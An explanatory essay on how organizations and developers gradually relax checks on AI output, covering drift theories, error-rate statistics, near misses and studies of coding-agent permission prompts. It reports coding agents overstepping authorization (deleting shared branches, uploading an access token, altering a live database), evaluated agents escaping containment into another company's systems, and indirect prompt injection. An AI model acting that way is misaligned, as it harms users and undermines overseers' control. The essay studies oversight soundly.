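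Snook's theory of practical drift comes from his study of a 1994 accident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. In practical drift, local practice slowly departs from written procedure. Each group's habits suit its own work and cause little trouble while the groups rarely interact. The habits become dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on each other and each assumes the other is following the written rules. Something similar could happen with AI-written code if a developer skims it, expecting a colleague to review it, and the colleague skims it, assuming the developer has already read it. Either habit might be safe if the other person checked the code fully.

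Dekker, who had defended adapting procedures in 2003, later wrote about "drift into failure". As *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the idea, organizations under lasting competitive pressure move by small steps towards the boundary of safe operation, and each adaptation makes the next one easier to justify. The essay *Conditions, Not Causes* emphasizes that each decision looks reasonable to the people making it. It also applies the theory to AI agents, but acknowledges that this is the essayist's inference, not Dekker's. Dekker's theory is the broadest of these, which makes it hard to test, because an investigator can find a series of small, reasonable decisions before almost any accident, and before most successes too.

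### Growing trust in AI output

The security researcher Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 essay. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes its main argument that companies treat the output of AI models as reliable, even though it is unpredictable and attackers sometimes influence it. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in material that the model will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. Because things usually go well, companies gradually reduce human oversight. In Rehberger's words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

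The argument is mainly about companies that build and deploy AI products. The risk is worse than in Vaughan's case because attackers, unlike NASA's O-rings, can study a system and wait until it is worth attacking. A quiet period is therefore an even poorer guide to what comes next.

Willison, a software developer, has also described the process as a user of these tools. Most coding agents ask for confirmation before almost every action. In his annual review *2025*, Willison (2025) admits that he runs them with confirmations switched off "all the time" despite knowing the risks, and says the problem is that nothing bad has happened so far. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), he reports that he no longer reviews every line that agents write, even for software that other people will use. The essay *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*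 contrasts this with Willison's earlier "golden rule" of committing no code that he could not explain to somebody else.

Willison defends the change by comparing the agent to another team in a large company. A manager who receives an image-resizing service from colleagues reads the documentation, tries the service, and looks at the code only if something goes wrong. But Willison acknowledges that an AI agent, unlike those colleagues, has no professional reputation to protect and cannot answer for its mistakes.

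This is one of the clearest accounts of an operator's standards shifting, because the earlier standard is in writing. It doesn't settle whether the shift was a mistake. NASA kept postponing a permanent repair to the O-rings, so its growing tolerance did not reflect a better seal. Coding agents, by contrast, have improved quickly, and less checking may be reasonable for routine tasks like the one Willison mentions, a small web service that runs a database query and returns the result. The danger is that confidence earned on routine tasks spreads to difficult ones. Willison gives no count of errors that got through, so outsiders can't tell how far this has happened. There is separate user data on how often other developers approve agents' actions without much thought.

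### AI developers and the people who use their tools

Barkett and colleagues turn from operators to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. From the Challenger launch, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, they draw four mechanisms:

- **Production pressure:** people who urge caution have to prove that something is unsafe, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
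- **False assurance:** an organization treats the absence of disaster as evidence of safety.
- **Structural secrecy:** safety information fails to reach the people with the authority to act on it.
- **Eroded oversight:** regulators come to depend on the companies they are supposed to check.

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four are present in AI development. Companies race each other to release models, and take good test results and earlier releases without incident as reassurance. Safety researchers have resigned and complained publicly that products came before safety. The companies also write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing employees doing much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator.

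Barkett and colleagues' most recent example is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into another company's production systems. The incident shows that containment failed, but not that people had gradually learned to tolerate warnings beforehand, as the theory requires. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this gap, describing the evidence as consistent with normalization but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

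They suggest a partial test, which is to look at what usually comes before a change in a company's safety policies. Revisions should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing risk. Similarly, it makes sense to ask whether a team that uses AI tools relaxed its reviews after measuring the error rate or just before a deadline.

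Operators play a substantial part in only one of the three cases, Three Mile Island. According to Barkett and colleagues, control-room staff there had grown used to handling small anomalies informally, because treating each one as a possible crisis was impractical. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators had not been trained for that combination of faults. But those readings might have misled even a crew that had reported every earlier anomaly. The accident illustrates the danger of workarounds no better than it illustrates Leveson's point that people need accurate information to rescue a system.

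Production pressure and false assurance apply directly to operators. A doctor who is running late has a reason to sign an AI-drafted note without reading it, and doing so gets easier after a month of notes that seemed fine. Eroded oversight mostly concerns companies and regulators. It affects operators when everyone else has stopped checking and their review is the only safeguard left.

Operators can contribute to structural secrecy when they don't pass on what they know. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacist finds and corrects several wrong doses but never reports them. Those patients are safe, but the hospital has no record of the tool's errors and may decide to use it on a ward without a pharmacist. A useful informal check can therefore lead an organization to normalize a risk it doesn't know about.

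### The cases that ended harmlessly

A serious objection to all these theories is that their best-known examples come from disasters. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of normalized deviance in every sector. This makes normalized deviance look common, but the more common it is, the more often it must end without a disaster.

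In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, 900 have come to accept some departure from a safety norm. Nine of those 900 have a disaster, as does one of the other 100. The disaster rate is 1% in both groups, so the normalization made no difference in this example. Investigators of the ten disasters would still find normalized deviance in nine of them and might conclude that it was the cause. Nobody has the real figures, because organizations rarely investigate departures that cause no harm.

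NASA's records contain a hint of the same problem. The words "acceptable risk" appeared on engineering charts for other parts of the shuttle as well, and more than 700 parts were in the same failure-severity category as the boosters. NASA routinely accepted anomalies, and most did not destroy a shuttle. Normalization alone is therefore a poor predictor of disaster, although some of the decisions may have been unsound and turned out well by luck.

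Vaughan's 1996 book on Challenger made a prediction that supports the theory. It ended by warning that budget pressure had returned to NASA and that history was repeating itself. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth. Foam had hit earlier shuttles too, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Vaughan recounts that shortly after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager held up a similar piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

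Before the Columbia accident, Vaughan warned that the organizational causes of the Challenger accident remained in place, and the official investigation of Columbia reached the same conclusion. Because she gave the warning in advance, it is better evidence than an explanation found afterwards. It named neither a date nor a part, but it was more specific than a prediction of another accident, which anyone who thought the shuttle was dangerous could have made.

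Hindsight is another difficulty because people often decide what counted as deviant only after an accident. Fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference before the Challenger launch. The commission called the seven who had opposed launching to testify and none of those in favour. It also examined risk charts for the boosters alone, which made routine NASA language look unusually reckless. Vaughan corrected for hindsight by reconstructing the decisions in the order people made them, but still knew from the start which part had failed and which records to read.

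One way to limit hindsight bias is to compare practice with an expectation recorded beforehand. NASA's engineers had predicted no O-ring damage, and Willison had written down a rule about explaining code, so an observer could have noticed either shift before anything went wrong. Many workplaces that use AI have no such record. Barkett and colleagues point out that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. If a hospital never decides how many errors it will tolerate from an AI tool, or how much checking the job requires, nobody can later show that its checks have become less thorough.

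### Improvisation in air traffic control

After three books about how things go wrong, Vaughan looked for a case in which people mostly got things right. *Dead Reckoning* (2021) is a study of American air traffic control based on fieldwork at four facilities in New England. Its account of improvisation is much more favorable than a reader of her Challenger book might expect.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which runs the air traffic control system, tends to introduce the same rules and equipment everywhere, although no two facilities handle the same airspace. Controllers therefore ask how they can make a change work where they are. In *Q&A with Diane Vaughan, Author of Dead Reckoning* (Au, 2022), Vaughan says that some of their informal solutions worked so well that they became official. *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), a review of the book, quotes Vaughan's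 view that such "improvised tools of repair" have helped the system last.

Vaughan gives an example from a radar facility that opened near Boston in 2004. Controllers who had worked elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms moved into a large, bright one, where they struggled to hear each other and supervisors could not reach them quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers redesigned the layout, split the central ring of desks into two smaller rings with more exits, and changed how the facility divided its airspace. The facility later became a model for others.

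On 11 September 2001, controllers landed 4,395 aircraft in about two and a quarter hours without incident, though they had never done anything like it. One of them told Vaughan that the work depended on structure and routine, and that "if we have to improvise, we improvise from the base".

Vaughan, the sociologist who described normalized deviance, does not think departing from a standard procedure is dangerous in itself. She attributes much of the difference between the two agencies to how much say their staff had. Controllers argued openly with colleagues and managers, belonged to a union, and from the 1990s had a legal right to take part in designing new technology. At NASA, engineers with doubts deferred to the hierarchy.

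What each group changed, and how soon it could see the results, may matter as much. Controllers changed their methods but still aimed to keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and they could see within moments if two were getting too close. NASA changed how much damage it considered safe, and it found out how the O-rings had performed only after each flight.

The comparison can't show which of these differences was decisive. Controllers also handled standard aircraft, while the shuttle was experimental, and they all did the same kind of job after the same hard training. Vaughan chose air traffic control for its good record, which reverses the selection problem because the comparison leaves out improvisations that ended badly in less successful organizations.

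The controllers' skill was not permanent either. Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) describes an apprenticeship in which trainees handled live traffic until their responses became automatic, freeing them to notice anomalies early. Vaughan told Au that the FAA later shortened the training to relieve a staff shortage, while more aircraft were flying automated routes. When an aircraft left its route, neither the pilots nor the new controllers could handle it well, and Vaughan considers this a continuing risk.

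## What a run of good results does and does not show

Safety-II and the theories of drift both depend on what people can infer from an AI tool's success so far. Hollnagel and colleagues stress that everyday work mostly succeeds, while Leveson warns that success breeds overconfidence. Neither point settles how much confidence a particular run of successes deserves. Simple statistics can help by showing which error rates a clean record rules out.

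### The rule of three

Suppose an AI tool makes a harmful error in a fraction p of its outputs, and the errors are independent of each other. Each output has a 1 − p chance of being free of harmful errors, so the chance of n such outputs in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that gives the run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

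According to the rule of three, if there are no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. By this rule, a complication that has not occurred in 60 patients could still affect one patient in 20.

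The same arithmetic applies to an AI tool that makes a harmful error in 0.5% of its outputs. Someone who uses it 200 times has a 37% chance of seeing no error, since 0.995^200 is about 0.37. If 100 people in a hospital each used it 200 times, about 37 could truthfully tell colleagues it had never failed. Each of their records would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 1.5%, three times the real one.

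A clean record is much better evidence against common errors than against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for sets of test prompts that companies use to see whether an AI model will produce harmful output. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts. That result raises the odds that its rate of harmful answers is 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but raises the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur therefore thinks that clean results have some value, but that no test set of feasible size can certify the absence of very rare harms. Similarly, an operator who has had a good month with a tool cannot conclude that it is free of very rare errors.

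### Errors nobody noticed

The rule of three assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, advises readers who see a claim of "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The upper bound on the rate of all harmful errors is the bound on noticeable ones divided by the share the operator notices. After 200 apparently clean outputs, the bound on noticeable errors is 1.5%. The bound on all harmful errors is therefore 2.5% if the operator notices 60% of them, and 15% if the operator notices only 10%. However many months go by, there is no bound for the hypothetical developer who approves an AI agent's requests without reading them and never looks at what it did.

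The trials also have to be independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI-controlled robots, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Office work can have the same problem. If a doctor's 200 AI-drafted notes come from ten very similar visits by each of 20 patients, they may provide little more evidence than 20 independent trials. Twenty trials without an error don't rule out an error rate of 13.9%.

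Finally, the past cases have to resemble the next one. Suppose the hypothetical pharmacist has found no errors in 200 suggested doses, of which ten were for newborns. The upper bound on the error rate is 1.5% for children in general but about 26% for newborns, because only ten of the cases are direct evidence about them. An operator who trusts the tool with a newborn because of the other 190 cases is assuming that it works as well for newborns as for older children.

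### When a check is worth its cost

Even a known error rate does not determine whether someone should check the output. That also depends on how good the check is and what an error would cost. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a harmful error, d is the chance that the check catches it, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes $5 worth of somebody's time and catches 60% of harmful errors, each of which would cost $10,000. If the tool makes a harmful error in 0.5% of outputs, each check saves $30 on average and is clearly worth doing. If the error rate is 0.05%, each check saves $3 on average, which is less than it costs. The break-even rate is about one error in 1,200 outputs.

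A clean record has to be very long to show that the error rate is below that. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that bounding a failure rate below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995. The table combines such bounds with the example above.

| Clean outputs in a row | Highest error rate still plausible | Average saving from a check at that rate |
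|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $834 |
| 50 | 5.8% | $348 |
| 200 | 1.5% | $90 |
| 299 | 1% | $60 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | $6 |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | $3 |

Even after nearly 3,000 clean outputs, an operator cannot be 95% confident that the $5 check is no longer worth its cost. The table also assumes that every error in the run was detected. If only 60% were, the operator needs 6,000 clean outputs just to reach the break-even rate.

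However, insisting on 95% confidence can be too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that an upper bound can lead to poor decisions when people treat it as their best estimate. Suppose the check in the example cost $50 instead of $5. After 200 clean outputs, the bound of 1.5% makes the check look worth $90, so the operator keeps checking. But someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely would now estimate the rate at about 0.5%. At that rate the check is worth only $30, so the operator should stop checking.

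The paper recommends starting from what the operator already knows about the tool, such as its record elsewhere, and using the full range of plausible rates. It also cautions that supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice. Another common starting point halves the estimate in this example to about 0.25%, although the $5 check is worth doing on either estimate.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between the person who does the checking and the person harmed by an error. The pharmacist spends the time, but a child suffers if the dose is wrong. An operator who considers only the consequences for themselves will stop checking too early, and a manager who has to meet a staffing budget may do the same. *R-BED* adds that a small expected loss never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. For a dose that could kill, the pharmacist may reasonably keep checking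 well after the average benefit of a check falls below the value of the time it takes.

### Is checking less "complacency"?

Accident investigators often call an operator complacent for monitoring a reliable machine too little. If the condition above is right, some of these operators were behaving sensibly. For example, a pharmacist who knows the error rate is 0.05% and counts the full cost of an error loses an average of $2 on each check.

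The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki made this kind of argument in 2000. They held that nobody can call operators complacent without establishing how often they should have checked. Someone who checked as often as the risk justified, and still missed a rare fault, was unlucky. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on aviation safety, quotes their conclusion that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

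*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best way for people to divide their attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, and compares this with data from earlier experiments. People working with constantly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

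That result does not fully excuse the participants, since their monitoring was still poor overall. In the model, the best pattern of looking also stayed the same however reliable the automation was, which the simple formula would not lead us to expect. What counts as rational checking evidently depends on the penalties included in a model and the choices available to the operator.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had decided to check less when little was at stake or when the tool had done well so far, much in line with the formula. Others realized only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One said the AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Moray and Inagaki's defence applies much better to the deliberate choices than to the accidental lapses.

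### The cost of no longer looking

An operator needs to know p to make a deliberate decision to stop checking, but learns p mostly by checking. Suppose the hypothetical developer reads the AI agent's first 200 requests, finds nothing wrong, and then approves the next 5,800 unread. This may feel like a record of 6,000 successes, but unless errors come to light in some other way, the developer still has evidence from only 200 requests and would not find out if the error rate had risen.

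The rate can change overnight when the supplier updates the model. Kaur stresses that a test result depends on the particular model and on how people test it. *Physical AI* makes a similar point about robots, where changing even the rate at which the controller runs alters the system under evaluation. Resetting n to zero after every update, as a strict reading of this point requires, is usually excessive, because a new version tends to resemble the old one and may well be better. But the operator cannot tell from the old record which kinds of error the update has removed or introduced, and may not even know about the update.

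Random sampling is the usual remedy. If the developer reads one request in ten, chosen at random, the average cost falls from $5 to 50 cents per request. After 2,000 requests, the developer will have read 200. If all 200 were clean, the bound of 1.5% applies to the whole stream, including the 1,800 unread requests. If the reading catches only 60% of errors, the bound rises to 2.5%. The record keeps growing as long as the sampling continues.

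The outputs to check have to be chosen at random. A reviewer who checks only odd-looking outputs also reads just a fraction of the total, and may catch more errors per hour than one who samples randomly. But those checks provide no bound on errors in outputs that look ordinary. If the AI's mistakes start to look more ordinary, the reviewer will find fewer of them and may conclude that the tool has improved.

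Sampling gives little protection, however. A one-in-ten sample with a 60% chance of detection catches about 6% of errors, and it can be slow to reveal a change. If an update raised the error rate to 5%, the developer would have to read 99 requests to have a 95% chance of catching at least one error. By then the agent would have made about 990 requests, roughly 50 of them harmful. A sample is a reasonable substitute for full checking where errors do little harm or are easy to undo. Otherwise, the operator has good reason to go back to checking everything after an update, until the new version has its own record.

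### When a lucky escape counts as a success

The calculations so far assume that operators correctly record each result as a success or a failure. Near misses make this difficult. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define them as events in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organizations learn too little from them because people count them as successes.

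In their first study, NASA employees, contractors and students rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager who had a near miss much like the one who succeeded, and significantly differently from the one who failed. If a company judged its developers this way, a developer whose AI agent deleted the wrong files but who happened to have a backup would get much the same appraisal as one whose agent deleted nothing.

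A second set of studies tested whether near misses change what people do next. Dillon and Tinsley's supplementary material shows that both groups in one experiment saw the same failure data, and one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible revision of risk estimates did not account for these results. A past event that did no harm is some evidence of low risk, but participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. An operator may similarly agree that an AI tool is wrong once in every 200 outputs and still come to feel that it will not be wrong today.

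Counting a near miss as an error also raises the upper bound on the tool's error rate. With no errors in 200 outputs, the bound is 1.5%. If one output was wrong and did no harm only because a colleague happened to spot it, the bound is about 2.4%. NASA's engineers faced a similar choice about whether to count O-ring damage as a failure when the shuttle came home safely.

In later experiments, the effect depended on how people understood the near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), Dillon and Tinsley asked people how they would respond to an approaching hurricane. People who knew of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to say they would protect themselves than those who knew of no near miss. Knowing of a near miss with conspicuous bad consequences did not have this effect. The difference seemed to come from optimism, because people's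 general willingness to take risks stayed the same.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) makes a similar distinction. People take more risks after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not occur. *Interpreting Near Misses*, an AIHA article for workplace-safety specialists, calls this kind "resilient" because people credit their own precautions. In a "vulnerable" near miss, they recognize that luck saved them. The same deleted file can be either kind, because the developer may conclude that the backup system works or that only last night's backup prevented a disaster.

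Near misses can make people more careful outside the laboratory too. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion?* (Shum and Xin, 2022) used phone app data to follow drivers before and after near-miss accidents. Afterwards, they drove about 13 kilometres less and cut their highway use by 43%. A driver who nearly crashes is frightened at once and has little doubt about what almost happened, while someone who hears a week later that a colleague corrected an AI-drafted letter has much less reason to be frightened. The hurricane experiments and the driving data both suggest that people respond to how vivid the danger was, which may have little to do with how likely it is to recur.

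### Missing errors in code that looked fine

In the main part of their study, published in October 2026, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people notice errors when a coding agent's work seems to have succeeded. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed visibly in two others, with a comment that exposed the problem. In the last two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but violated a requirement. One billing program, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The instructions had told participants that the automatic checks covered only basic functionality.

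Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If someone who catches 39% of errors finds none in 200 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.8%, and that person's confidence would be a poor guide to it.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check of the code, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. Some reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In 35 cases, participants ran a relevant test that produced evidence of the defect, but in five of those they did not recognize what the evidence meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where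 they did not.

Nine of 12 participants caught the billing defect, but only one of 12 caught a defect in a program that merged overlapping class times. Such differences in detection affect whether a check is worth its cost. With an error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $10,000, a check that catches 75% of errors saves $37.50 on average, while one that catches 8% saves about $4, less than the $5 it costs. An operator who considers only the error rate when deciding how much to check may spend time on a check that catches few errors.

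Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct task came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. One good result may have been enough to restore their trust.

The evidence for this is thin. The 24 tasks came from 12 participants and the 11 tasks from only six, so one or two unusual people could have produced much of the difference. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, the true detection rate in that group could plausibly be as high as 41%. The tasks also differed between the groups, and some defects were much harder to find than others. The difference remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty, but that adjustment is rough because it was based on about a dozen attempts at each task.

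A broader comparison found no effect. Participants caught 38.9% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. The researchers had a reason to look at timing separately, because they had expected the effect to be strongest on the next task. They still describe the timing result as suggestive and say larger studies should vary the timing of the warning independently.

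Halfway through the experiment, after three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They performed extra checks about as often as before, but recognized more of the defects. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Their confidence barely changed, so learning that they had missed errors seems to have improved their work without making them much better at judging it.

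The experiment probably differs most from ordinary work in how often the agent was wrong. Two-thirds of its first attempts contained a defect, whereas an operator whose tool fails once in 200 outputs sees long runs of correct work between failures. If correct results do reduce the operator's attention, the operator becomes less likely to catch an error as the run gets longer, and each further output that looks correct is weaker evidence that the tool is working.

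## Permission requests from coding agents as a case of dropped checks

Coding agents are AI programs that write code, run it, inspect the output and try again. They often produce long runs of uneventful results. Like the hypothetical developer, many real ones approve an agent's requests without reading them. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most data on operators working around an AI safeguard.

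### Why a coding agent asks first

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code as read-only by default, meaning that it could read files freely but needed the user's approval to edit them or run commands. Willison thinks this default makes sense, because one mistaken command could wipe a user's files and an attacker's hidden instructions could make the agent steal passwords.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives three examples from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning the agent pursued the user's goal in ways the user had not authorized.

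Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a secret, without leaving a trace in the code. Someone who reads only the finished code can miss these actions, so the permission request may be the only point at which a person could notice them.

### How users treat the requests

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for its work.

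Many users see few permission requests or none. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or chosen not to be asked again about commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

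The approval rate alone doesn't measure how often people approve requests without reading them. If only 3% of requests deserve refusal, someone who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%, and Anthropic accepts that most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. The comparison with plans is suggestive, but people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach. To test whether people read the requests, a researcher has to plant one that should be refused.

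### A planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request did not run anything dangerous.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. In the condition for when a check is worthwhile, d was therefore 0.136, so the request prevented about a seventh of the harm that a perfect check would have prevented. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

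The decline looks like habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not report whether the command's timing was randomized. If it was not, testers who received more requests may have differed from the others, for example by working faster.

A bigger problem is that the testers were not working on their own projects. They had little to lose, and approving everything in a disposable environment may be sensible. Developers reason this way in ordinary work too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own code might therefore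 catch more than 13.6%.

They might also catch less, because the planted command was clearly dangerous, while Anthropic's engineers say that overeager actions usually look like reasonable problem-solving. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more, so the figure is a poor estimate of how working developers perform. It is still strong evidence that a person can click through a serious warning even when they know someone is evaluating them.

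An experiment outside the company supports the same conclusion. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions under different permission systems. Most of the actions that overreached went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Letting people write their own rules in advance did not help, because they set most of the rules to "ask". They therefore still made those decisions at the permission prompts, where they were already approving too much.

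### The case that supervision moved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) supports a kinder interpretation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.

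Anthropic infers that people change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. A proponent of Safety-II would see this as adaptation, because people have moved their limited attention from a long series of mostly harmless requests to the points where their judgement matters.

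The rejected plans fit this account, and so does Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average. Someone who had to approve all ten would spend much of the session on details they had deliberately handed over. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of being faster.

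Most of those details also carry little risk. In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface appeared irreversible, although an AI model made that classification, sometimes without information about what happened next. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

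Independent surveys suggest that users still scrutinize some requests more than others. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56.1% said they would never grant full administrative access. The survey also found that 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected agents while they worked.

### The case that the safeguard was emptied

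The rise in interruptions offers only limited reassurance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. If a turn contains about ten actions, they interrupt less than once per hundred actions.

Many of those interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would call for more input anyway. The two trends are averages across users, so they don't show that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more.

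If supervision had only moved elsewhere, developers who gave agents more autonomy should have relied more on other safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this in a survey of 203 developers. They compared the autonomy that developers granted in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. Greater autonomy was not significantly associated with the use of any other safeguard.

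Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. These figures may include developers who did so only for internet access, which is often harmless. Fewer developers, 21%, often approved access to passwords or other sensitive files without reading the request.

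Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved requests without reading them, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This counts against relying on warnings to make developers more careful, although it does not show that hearing about incidents causes unread approvals.

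Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither used a representative sample. Respondents may also have overstated how careful they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default.

The two interpretations are easier to reconcile when we consider which errors each kind of supervision can catch. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the most common reason developers gave for intervening, cited by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way. Only 34% said they intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone watching can correct a misunderstanding that develops over several minutes, but a command that deletes files may finish before they can react.

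Approving a plan does not replace checking individual commands. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", possibly meaning only the copies on their own machine. A plan to delete old branches would have looked fine, but the agent's specific command would have deleted the shared versions. There is fairly good evidence that experienced users supervise the direction of the work, but little evidence that they have replaced the check on dangerous commands. Developers lost most of their protection against those commands unless they had set up another barrier, such as an isolated environment.

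### Why reviewing the work is hard

A developer who stops approving actions one at a time can still review the agent's work afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they checked the result once the agent had finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people do this with a web-browsing agent. The studies took place at a large technology company and had 12 participants each.

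In the first, participants used the agent's ordinary record of its work, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

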